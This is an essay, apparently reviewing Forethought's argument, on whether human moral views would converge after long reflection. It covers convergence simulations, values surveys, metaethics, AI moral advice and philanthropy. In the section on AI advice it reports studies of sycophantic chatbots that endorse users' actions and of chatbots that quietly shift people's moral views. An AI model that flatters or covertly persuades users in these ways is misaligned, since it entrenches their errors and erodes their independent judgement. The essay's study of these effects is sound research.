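But a narrow target requires the two views to end up almost identical, and the chance of that falls faster than the gap grows. A hundred times as much reflection makes two views about a hundred times less likely to finish within a small fixed distance of each other in two dimensions, and about ten billion times less likely in ten. In the comments on the forum summary, OscarD objected that nothing justified the choice of two dimensions, but thought the general effect would also hold in ten. Moorhouse agreed that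 he and MacAskill had chosen two only to suit the diagram. A larger number seems more realistic, since ethics contains many separate questions.

The model leaves out everything that might bring people together. It assumes that everyone starts in the same place, nobody influences anyone else, every direction is equally likely, and the steps never get smaller. Even a weak pull towards a common point would stop views from drifting apart indefinitely. After 10,000 steps without any pull, two views are typically about 141 units apart. If each step also closes 1% of the distance to the common point, the gap levels off at about 10 units.

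A gap of ten units could still be too wide for a very narrow target, but it would stop growing. Optimists think reflection does pull people together, so the model can't refute them. But it does show that people with similar views now could end up far apart.

Philosophers say a person reaches *reflective equilibrium* when they have revised their general principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other until the two fit. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used computer simulations to test whether ten agents who followed this method separately would reach the same result.

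In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of one central case and a limit on how far other cases can differ from it. Each agent considers the cases one at a time, and some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the case. The design guarantees that every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium. With five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the two in which an agent accepts or rejects every case.

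Agents that began with different rules agreed on almost nothing, and ten agents typically reached close to ten different equilibria. Agents that began with the same rule agreed more but still tended to diverge, and they diverged further when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another choice to make. The agents reliably reached only a few equilibria when they also shared other things, including the order in which they considered cases, their habits for resolving conflicts and their ranking of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share all of these.

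An earlier model, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, gives more hopeful results. Its agents can see all the relevant sentences at once, and they look for a simple theory that fits their commitments without moving too far from where they began. Researchers used this model to run 13,000 small artificial debates, each about seven sentences, with two random starting positions per debate. In 2,444 of the debates, each starting position led to exactly one fully settled view, and in 648 of those, or about a quarter, the two views were the same. Agreement also grew in a weaker sense, as the share of pairs that could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% for starting positions to 31% for final ones.

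The researchers also tried every possible starting position in 30 of these debates. In a typical debate, reflection reduced about 870 starting positions to 22 final ones. But it didn't settle any individual question for everyone, since every sentence was accepted in at least one final position and rejected in at least one other.

Neither model contains a moral truth for the agents to discover, so the simulations can test whether the method produces agreement by itself, but not whether that agreement would be accurate. The agents also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their rules and judgements would converge faster, as judges do when they follow earlier rulings. Teachers may have a similar effect when they tell students which analysis of a thought experiment is most widely accepted. But these practices can also spread an influential person's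 mistake, and a community that agreed because of them might be no closer to the truth.

### Whether values have been improving and converging

The other argument for optimism comes from history. Over the past few hundred years, prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy, women and sex have changed in ways that most people now regard as progress. As Forethought notes, most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people's values improved because they became wiser and better educated, the improvement might continue.

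For past moral progress to support WAM-convergence, values should be growing more alike as well as better. Forethought thinks they seem to be converging towards liberal democracy. It cites the World Values Survey, an international programme that has polled people about their values since 1981. As societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, they tend to become less traditional and put more weight on self-expression.

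However, the moral views of two societies can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, and people in both places became more accepting of homosexuality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable it is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

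Researchers also compared the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 of the survey's questions between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of them. Countries diverged most on tolerance and personal freedom, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. For example, when the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest figures, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Neighbouring countries tended to become more alike, though, and the global divergence slowed over time.

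Everyday manners have also loosened across societies over time, but they still differ between cultures. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports this from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for behavior in ordinary situations.

The surveys are evidence that the world's values have not been steadily converging, at least since 1981. They are much weaker evidence about what people would value after long reflection. National averages can change because of politics, migration or a new generation, even if nobody has thought harder about ethics. Four decades is also too short to rule out convergence over several centuries.

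Even if values had been converging, they might not have been converging on the right ones. People today judge the past by modern values, so history unsurprisingly seems to them to have improved. A society that had developed very different values could also see progress in its own history.

Past values moving towards ours is not, by itself, evidence that values tend to move towards the truth. This gives us no reason to doubt that the abolition of slavery was real progress, and the arguments against slavery are as strong as ever.

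The causes of past changes may not last either. Forethought considers the possibility that liberal values spread in one large, partly accidental wave. If the industrial revolution had begun in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, in which case they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further progress.

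OscarD suggested a more hopeful explanation in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. As people become richer and happier, they may have more time and emotional energy for ethics, and fewer will grow up with abuse that can damage their moral character. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that even the very rich have other ways to spend their leisure and still care about social competition. OscarD also doubted that these changes would be enough to bring everyone to the correct values.

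Moral progress is also easy to overestimate. Moral successes are easier to notice than failures, partly because saying that the world has got worse in some respect often means defending an unpopular view. Forethought uses total utilitarianism to illustrate this. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian may regard the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Utilitarians could dispute some of these examples, and people with other moral views would give different ones, but few would find steady improvement in every area.

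Even a reliable cause of past moral progress might not correct the mistakes that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment because they could protest, strike and persuade others. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do any of this. Designers could make digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain about it, even if it is bad for them. People who will never exist can't object to not being created, though on many views it is good to create more happy lives. A civilisation could therefore satisfy everyone who can complain and still be making several of the mistakes that would deprive it of most of its potential value.

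These groups need other people to speak for them. OscarD thought that a small number of people who actively look for moral truth might gradually influence everyone else. In the random-walk model, these people would supply the weak pull that keeps views from drifting apart forever. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are, on average, more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily even among people who reason very well.

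OscarD thought that truth-seekers could still have some effect even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. The danger would be a truth so complicated that simpler ideas spread faster. Even then, OscarD suggested, a simple idea such as total utilitarianism might closely approximate the messier truth. That would be reassuring if many different futures were nearly as good as the best, but on a fussy view, a small error about what to create could still lose most of the value.

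## Whether reflection would converge if moral realism is true, and if it is false

Surveys and history can't show where people would end up after far more reflection than anyone has yet managed. Forethought therefore rests its main argument against WAM-convergence on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, whether or not moral realism is true, most people with power would probably not both share the correct view and act on it. In steps, the argument is:

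1. Moral realism is either true or false.
2. If it is true, the correct moral view is probably far from what most people want, and would strike them as weird or even alien.
3. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people will tend to avoid learning such a view.
4. If moral beliefs need not motivate, people may learn the view and not act on it.
5. If realism is false, a view can be correct only relative to someone, as the view that person would hold after ideal reflection.
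6. People start from different values and would choose to reflect in different ways, so their ideal views would almost certainly differ on something important.
7. WAM-convergence is therefore unlikely whether realism is true or false.

Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if realism is true, and some made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose realism has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 60% chance that most people learn the correct view, and then a 50% chance that they act on it. If it is false, the chance of WAM-convergence is 1%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155, and nearly all of it comes from the case where realism is true. Someone who hopes for convergence therefore has most to gain by arguing against steps 2 to 4.

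### If there are moral facts

Step 2 doesn't follow from realism alone, because moral facts could be independent of what people want and still be close to what people already believe. Similarly, the truths of arithmetic don't depend on what anyone wants, but most children find them unsurprising.

This step depends on the earlier argument that great futures are rare. If the best use of a galaxy is to create some experience that no human has ever had, the correct view will seem strange to nearly everyone. But if an easygoing view is correct, common-sense utopia may already be near-best, and the correct view would favor roughly what most people already wanted.

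The philosopher Sharon Street offers a different reason to expect a gap. Natural selection shaped human values by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors leave descendants. If we had evolved to live more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill the young of their rivals. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had led us to moral facts that played no part in it. Street concludes that we should reject realism. A realist who accepts her account of evolution but not her conclusion has to worry that the moral truth is far from anything we care about, and that we might never find it, since reflection starts from the values evolution gave us. Many realists reply that evolution also gave us a general ability to reason. We use it to discover truths about infinite numbers that were no help to our ancestors, and we may be able to use it in ethics too.

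Derek Parfit, one of realism's best-known defenders, was much more hopeful about shared beliefs. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions (Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism) support the same principles, and said that their supporters "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*. On Parfit's reading, Kantians tell us to follow the principles everyone could rationally will. Parfit thought everyone has strong reasons to want the outcomes that are best from an impartial point of view, so the principles everyone could will are the ones that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Rule consequentialists recommend these same principles. They are also very likely the only principles nobody could reasonably reject, which is the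 contractualist test.

Critics from all three traditions replied that Parfit had misrepresented their view and biased the result towards one of the others. Baumann grants the convergence for the sake of argument, but objects that theories can agree on which acts are wrong and still disagree about why. This objection is a problem for Parfit's defence of realism, but it matters less for the long-term future, because groups that agreed about every possible act could work together without agreeing on the reasons.

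The bigger difficulty for WAM-convergence is that the shared principle doesn't specify what "best" means. Two people can accept that everyone should follow the principles that would make things go best, and still disagree about whether a galaxy of small, blissful minds is better than a galaxy of large, wise ones. Parfit's argument doesn't settle that question, even if it succeeds.

Parfit also made a broader prediction, the Convergence Claim. According to a reader's outline of the chapter, *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), he claimed that nearly all people would have sufficiently similar beliefs about values and reasons if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He attributed existing disagreements to causes such as self-interest, factual mistakes, borderline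 cases and questions that have no precise answer. As an example of existing agreement, he gave the belief that suffering is bad for the sufferer, and also bad from an impartial standpoint when the sufferer doesn't deserve it.

The outline raises two doubts about Parfit's prediction of agreement. If a stubborn attachment to one's beliefs counts as a distorting influence, Parfit may be assuming the agreement he wants to predict. And people may agree that suffering is bad only because "suffering" already means an experience that is bad to have. Even if Parfit can answer both doubts, people who agree about what to prevent may still disagree about what to create.

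### Whether people would act on what they learned

Parfit's prediction is about belief, but WAM-convergence also requires action. Internalists about moral judgement think that believing a moral claim necessarily brings some motivation, so anyone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong becomes more averse to stealing, other things being equal. Externalists think that someone could sincerely come to believe that stealing is wrong without becoming any more averse to it.

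Forethought sees a problem whether internalism or externalism about moral motivation is true. If internalism is true, people who suspect that the moral truth would require large sacrifices of them may prefer not to learn it, which may be why many of us dislike lectures about our duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people may accept that they have this duty and still not give.

Avoiding the moral truth may be hard. Someone who stays away from moral arguments for fear of discovering a demanding duty already thinks there may be such a duty, and if internalism is true, that suspicion should motivate them a little. Moral knowledge can also spread and last. If 2% of the remaining holdouts came to believe the truth in each generation, and their descendants kept believing it, fewer than half would remain after 35 generations. But people could still do lasting damage if they avoided the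 truth until they had made decisions that later generations can't undo.

Externalism also leaves room for optimism. Externalists deny that moral beliefs must motivate, but many of them think that most people want to do what is right. How many people would act on an unwelcome truth is then a question for psychology. Nebel (2012), discussing Parfit's rule consequentialism, imagines a world in which nobody's moral beliefs motivate them at all. On Parfit's account, accepting a principle means believing that it is true, not wanting to follow it, so everyone in this world could accept the correct principles and live exactly as before. Real people aren't like this, but a very strange and demanding moral truth might bring them closer to it.

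The philosopher Michael Smith, an internalist, objected to relying on a general desire to do what is right. He thought that good people care directly about their friends, honesty and fairness, and that someone who cares about these things only because they are right makes a fetish of morality. WAM-convergence requires a very similar desire to the one Smith criticises, because people must want the good de dicto. If most good people are as Smith describes them, they may refuse to give up what they love for an unfamiliar moral truth. But the two kinds of motive can coexist. A parent can love a child directly and still want to know whether that love is leading them to treat other people badly.

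### If there are no moral facts

If realism is false, motivation is less of a problem, because what is good for someone to pursue depends on what they already care about. The difficulty is getting different people to agree. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, on which value depends on people's attitudes. (Philosophers often class this as a weak form of realism, but Forethought treats it as anti-realism.)

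On the simplest version of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, relative to you, if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean everyone coming to share your present preferences, including your special concern that you not starve. This won't happen, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it may not have to. Someone who would be satisfied with good lives for their family and friends, and a future that isn't terrible, has an easygoing view, which others can satisfy without sharing it.

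Idealised subjectivism is the more sophisticated view that what is valuable relative to you is what an improved version of you would value, perhaps one who knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for a very long time. This means people can be wrong about what they should value. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

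Michael Smith argued that people would all want the same things if they were fully rational, which he took to mean having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. He held that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and thought that the agreement moral arguments often produce was some evidence that fully rational people would converge. Bernard Williams accepted much the same conditions but thought that what people would want under them would depend on what each person wanted to begin with.

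The dispute depends on what counts as deliberating correctly. If it means removing mistakes and making one's desires consistent, some very unpleasant people will count as deliberating correctly. Street discusses an "ideally coherent" Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values contain no contradiction or factual error. She accepts that such a person would have reason to pursue his cruel aims, though she thinks real people are very unlike him. Smith could instead call a desire rational only if everyone would reach it by deliberating properly. That would make convergence true by definition but leave open whether anyone's desires are rational in this sense. Forethought adds that someone who became a subjectivist because they doubted objective moral standards has little reason to accept that there is an objectively correct way to reflect.

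Carlsmith, whose essay on idealised values MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, argues that even one person's reflection may have no single endpoint. He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny, intricate mirrors. The creature explains that this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. The creature may have seen something Carlsmith is missing, or it may have become an alien that happens to share his past. If the improved self's attitudes make things valuable, no independent moral fact could settle which is true.

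Someone could try to solve this by specifying the right procedure for reflection, but Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing one. For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods and reliably turn its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will think it opened their eyes, while one who only hears about it may consider it brainwashing. Full information doesn't settle which of them is right. We could use the altruist's present preferences to decide whether to include the novel, but those may be confused or in conflict. Using their idealised preferences would be circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

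These doubts go further than Forethought's argument requires, since Moorhouse and MacAskill need only show that different people's ideal views would differ. If Carlsmith is right, one person may have many ideal views, and only that person's choice can decide between them. It would then be unclear what an "accurate" view was, even relative to a single person. But Carlsmith also thinks these ideal views might agree on a good deal. It seems unlikely, for instance, that many of his possible improved selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

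### Two utilitarians who want different futures

Forethought calls the questions that facts and consistency leave open "free parameters". Its main example is two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so agree that the best future is the one with the most pleasure minus suffering.

These two people, here called Nora and Samuel, still have to decide what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Nora might choose serene contentment in very small minds, while Samuel might choose something like the rapture of great music, which needs much larger ones. If each thinks the kind of mind the other chose produces only a twentieth as much value from the same resources, a universe built to Nora's design is worth 1 on her view and 0.05 on his.

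If two people still disagree about what is valuable after reflection, at least one of them is mistaken if moral realism is true. If realism is false, they may both have all their facts right. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Parfit's remark that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Pleasures could instead be defined as the experiences that attract us, and pains as the ones that repel us, but people still might not agree to aim for whatever attracts most strongly. They value some experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and an addict can crave an experience without thinking it valuable.

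Outside utilitarianism, people would have even more questions to settle, including which exact theory of wellbeing to accept, whether anything else matters, and how quickly extra amounts of each good lose value. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how to weigh intuition against simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. If two people had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they would agree on all ten only 11% of the time. The questions probably aren't independent, since someone who values simplicity will let it guide many of their answers, but this would make agreement more likely only if other people valued it equally.

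Nora and Samuel might agree after all if the goodness of an experience is evident to whoever has it. Pain seems a little like this, because it is hard to imagine being in agony without realising it. If goodness is like this too, Nora and Samuel could try both experiences and find out which is better. Forethought sees some merit in this view and thinks that, if it is true, even very different beings could come to share the same values. But it advises against being at all confident in the view.

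Carlsmith's essay describes people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss and come out convinced that nothing is better. They may have discovered how good the experience is, or the machine may have changed what their brains find rewarding. Their sincere reports would be the same in both cases, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Comparing two experiences also requires a mind that can have both and remember them accurately. Even if Nora and Samuel agreed about how each experience feels, a society would still have to decide whether anything besides experience matters.

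Some commenters on the argument expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. This would bring people's values closer together even if realism is false. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but doubt that anyone can count on it, since reflection could enormously change both that person and everyone else. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

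### How close the agreement has to be

Step 6 is a threat only if small disagreements greatly reduce the future's value. Suppose a society gets ten questions slightly wrong, and each mistake removes the same percentage of the value that remains. If each removes 1%, the future keeps 90% of its value. If each removes 5%, it keeps 60%, which is still mostly great. If each removes 10%, it keeps only 35%.

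MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the losses would be large, because value per unit of resources probably has a fat tail, which would make the vast majority of experiences less than half as good as the best. But people who nearly agree with the correct view will choose an experience similar to the best rather than one at random, and a fat tail doesn't show how good the similar ones are. Near agreement could be enough if many of them are almost as good as the best, but if changing one detail of a mind can ruin it, near agreement may be worth very little. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer may matter more to the argument than the number of free parameters.

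Rough agreement would be enough on an easygoing view, but on a bounded view that counts goods and bads separately, people would need to agree very closely about what to avoid. The agreement about suffering that Parfit describes would be especially useful on the bounded view.

Realism may not require exact agreement either. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says he often uses "best" for things that are not worse than any of the others, so several things can be best. If a galaxy of explorers and a galaxy of contemplatives were both best in this sense, people could disagree about which to create without either side being mistaken. But this applies only to futures that are not worse than any other, and on a fussy view common-sense utopia isn't one of them.

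### Starting from lasting disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, think convergence is the wrong place to begin, whereas everyone discussed so far treats it as worth predicting. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They trace its influence on AI safety to Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humanity would want. They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

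Leibo and colleagues replace the axiom with the assumption that people will always disagree. They take their guiding image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who said moral progress is more like sewing together a huge, many-coloured quilt than like seeing some deep truth more clearly. One society may think that fairness means equal shares, while others think it means giving according to need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues think that more education and time to think don't make such disagreements go away. People live together anyway because they have courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, none of which requires them to share values. The researchers also warn that trying to find and implement one true set of values could become coercive.

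They deny that this is relativism, because people can still rigorously study which institutions keep conflict under control, even though the contents of norms vary. They also deny that anything goes. They rely on widely held rules of procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, which they defend as practical ways to protect a diverse society rather than as timeless truths.

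Moorhouse and MacAskill could accept much of this, since they also expect disagreement to last and put more hope in compromise. Their best reply is that a society can manage its conflicts well and still go badly wrong. Social peace depends on the groups that can bargain or cause trouble, and farmed animals and uncomplaining digital minds can do neither. To recognize wrongs done to them, people need a standard beyond keeping the peace, even if it is only their own considered values. Leibo and colleagues seem to need such a standard too, because they want societies to flourish as well as avoid violence.

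The evidence that disagreement persists also comes only from conditions people have actually lived in, and nobody has observed a million years of careful reflection. Leibo and colleagues say we should study whether humanity's long conversation leads to the truth rather than assume that it does, but by the same reasoning we shouldn't assume that it doesn't. Their practical advice still makes sense while the question is open, because a society with good ways to manage disagreement loses little if its members later agree. A society that relied on agreement and never reached it might have no peaceful way to decide what to do.

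## Whether AI advice, wealth, patience or self-interest would lead people to the good

Advanced AI may let people simulate ethical reflection. Forethought expects simulated thinking to become so abundant that each person could run billions of these reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from different assumptions. Advanced AI would probably also make people vastly richer, give patient investors time to build up more wealth than everyone else, and help people get more of what they want for themselves. Each of these changes might bring people closer to the good, even if today's values wouldn't converge by themselves.

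### Asking an AI what is best

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophy advances slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. He compared the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, some moral questions that seem unanswerable may just be too hard for humans. AI could also correct factual and logical errors, which may cause much of today's disagreement.

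In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics that generations of experts had failed to solve. But mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and software can often do it for them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse points out that a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of examples with uncontroversial right answers. Moral reasoning lacks such examples because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. He sees no strong reason why AIs couldn't reason about morality as genuinely as humans do, but he thinks it is reasonable to worry that they will learn an imitation that is closer to telling people what they want to hear.

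In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill credits ChatGPT with enormous help on his saturation view, mainly in formalising mathematics beyond his training. But an AI can show that a theory of value is consistent without showing that it is true. Current models' moral verdicts are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which changing how the story was told or how the question was put could change the verdict on the same moral conflict.

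Even if AI becomes very good at ethics, people still have to ask it the right question. Forethought notes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, then ask how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are mistaken. People devoted to a religion, to the environment or to the interests of biological humans may likewise rule out any answer that conflicts with their starting beliefs.

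Others may not want an answer. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after many years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but few people would cancel the present because of this. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may also fail to persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

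The most powerful people may be the least likely to reflect on their values, because a dictator has no equals and hears few objections. MacAskill told Wiblin that people tend to reflect on their values through dealing with others, and Wiblin added that this works best between equals.

### How AI advice already changes moral views

Experiments suggest that people are easier to persuade than this argument implies, even though they say they distrust AI on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies of 2,604 people in total, in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett found a significant aversion to AI moral advisers. People trusted these advisers less when their advice was utilitarian. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports similar distrust among 6,896 people in 12 countries, but these participants still tended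 to move towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties rather than consequences.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*) gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. AI-written advice changed people's answers just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a human philosopher. In a second experiment, some participants first used a chatbot that gave absurd advice, such as daily interpretive dance as a remedy for lazy teammates. When it later gave sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, it was as persuasive as a chatbot that had been helpful all along.

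Selfish advice moved people an average of 22 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15 for altruistic advice. This may partly be because people who already favoured the altruistic choice had less room to move towards it. In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though obviously bad reasons could make advice less persuasive.

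Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either for following moral rules or for maximising overall wellbeing. Each chatbot strengthened participants' leaning towards the view it argued for and left their leaning towards the other roughly unchanged. The difference was still there two weeks later.

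In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 participants rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Two weeks later, the 26 people who got both kinds of argument had moved in both directions, with low ratings up from 3.2 to 4.7 and high ones down from 7.5 to 7.0. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues say their checks rule this out as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

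These results make widespread agreement look easier to reach, because a few companies' AI systems already talk to a large share of humanity. But they are not evidence that the agreement would be accurate, since the same methods moved people towards either rules or consequences, and towards either strictness or leniency. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of people inside AI companies decide how these systems behave. He would like AIs to encourage users to reflect and to consider other people, without promoting a particular moral view.

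Companies may have a commercial reason to build AI advisers that flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering AI felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. If everyone has an adviser who agrees with them, more advice may only make people surer of the views they already hold.

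Nobody in these experiments had to give up anything very valuable, and the longest follow-up was about two weeks. People who change their minds about selling a laptop may still refuse to give up something far more valuable, such as a galaxy.

### Whether the very rich would run out of selfish wants

Advanced AI could make the people who decide humanity's future millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people care about themselves and, at least a little, about others. Extra money soon stops adding much to one's own life, whereas there are usually more people to help. So as people get richer, they should eventually spend most of each extra dollar on others. Forethought writes this as

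U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what someone spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f rises more and more slowly. For illustration, let f(x) be 1,000,000 × ln x. The next dollar they spend on themselves is then worth 1,000,000/x, while the next dollar they spend on others is always worth 1:

| Already spent on oneself this year | Value of the next dollar spent on oneself | Value of the next dollar spent on others |
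|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20 | 1 |
| $500,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 1 |

The two marginal-utility curves cross at $1 million, so this person spends the first million on themselves and gives away the rest. On an income of $100,000 they give nothing, on $2 million they give half, and on $1 billion they give 99.9%. If they cared a thousand times less about others, the curves would cross at $1 billion, and on an income of $1 trillion they would still give away 99.9%.

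Forethought accepts that most resources will probably go to the wants that take the most to satisfy, but points out that these wants may be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, or bigger works of art than a rival has.

Even a slight difference in strength between two wants that never level off could decide where nearly all the money goes. Suppose the person in the example also wants galaxies, and a dollar spent on galaxies is always worth 1.1 to them. They will then spend about $909,000 on ordinary comforts and everything else on galaxies. Other people get nothing, though this person cares about them almost as much as about galaxies. Such wants also make trade between groups harder.

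Today's billionaires are a partial test of whether wealth leads people to the good. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion and assumes a 5% return after inflation, so they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income.

The 6% figure is rough. According to Forethought's notes, people with more than $30 million gave away an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of this group's wealth, so Forethought assumes they gave about a quarter of the money. Because Forethought assumes billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, the estimate can't show whether they are more generous.

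The result also depends heavily on the 5% return. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* reports that billionaires' combined wealth rose from $16.1 trillion in 2025 to $20.1 trillion in 2026. If that whole $4 trillion counts as income, $50 billion is only 1.25% of it, though some of the rise comes from new billionaires and from gains on paper. Americans as a whole gave 1.22% of their income in 2021, according to figures reported by Fortune (2026). Billionaires may therefore give about five times the ordinary share of income or hardly more than it, depending on how we count income.

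Forethought also notes that giving may make up 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income. This supports half of the argument, since personal spending does seem to level off, but most of the money left over goes into further investment. If billionaires give that money away later, the low figures for annual giving understate how much they give overall.

The record of giving by the very rich is discouraging so far. The Giving Pledge is their public promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reported that only eight of the 22 deceased American signers had met the pledge in their lifetimes. According to a Forbes analysis reprinted by Graphic Online, the charitable giving of America's richest people equals 4.6% of their wealth, and 40% of them have given away less than 1%.

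More giving would also have to go to the right things. In *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (2026), Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle discuss the 50 Americans and couples who gave or pledged the most in 2025. The largest gifts went to universities, hospitals, medical research, foundations and savings accounts for charitable giving. Of the 22 donors who appear on the list most often, a dozen regularly fund the same causes, often their own family foundations. These donors may have concluded that their causes are best, but they seem more devoted to particular good causes than interested in finding the best ones.

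### Whether patient people would come to own the future

Altruistic values could also spread without anyone changing their mind. Most people prefer to enjoy things sooner, but someone who cares equally about people in every century has more reason to save, because invested wealth can help more people later. Altruists may also have more children for the same reason. Over time, they could own most of the world's wealth or make up most of its population.

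Suppose everyone earns a 5% return. Patient people spend 1% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 4%, while everyone else spends 4% and grows theirs by 1%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 157 years and 99% after about 314.

This process rewards saving, whatever the savings are for. If altruists and fanatics save at the same rate, their wealth relative to one another will never change. Suppose people with the correct values hold 1% of the patient group's wealth. They begin with 0.01% of all wealth and end up with nearly 1%. This nearly hundredfold gain could matter a great deal in a bargain, but patient people with different aims would hold almost all the rest.

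Some altruists would also lose influence because they are altruistic. A person who gives everything to the poor today has nothing left to invest, while an equally generous person who invests now and gives later can become very rich. American law limits this strategy for charitable foundations, which must spend 5% of their money every year, as Campbell and colleagues note. A foundation earning a 5% return could last forever but would never grow.

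A few early decisions could also settle the future before patient people's savings have grown. Forethought adds that patience itself might be a moral mistake. If it is right to care less about the distant future, the growth of patient people's savings will shift wealth away from those with the correct view.

### Hitting the target without aiming at it

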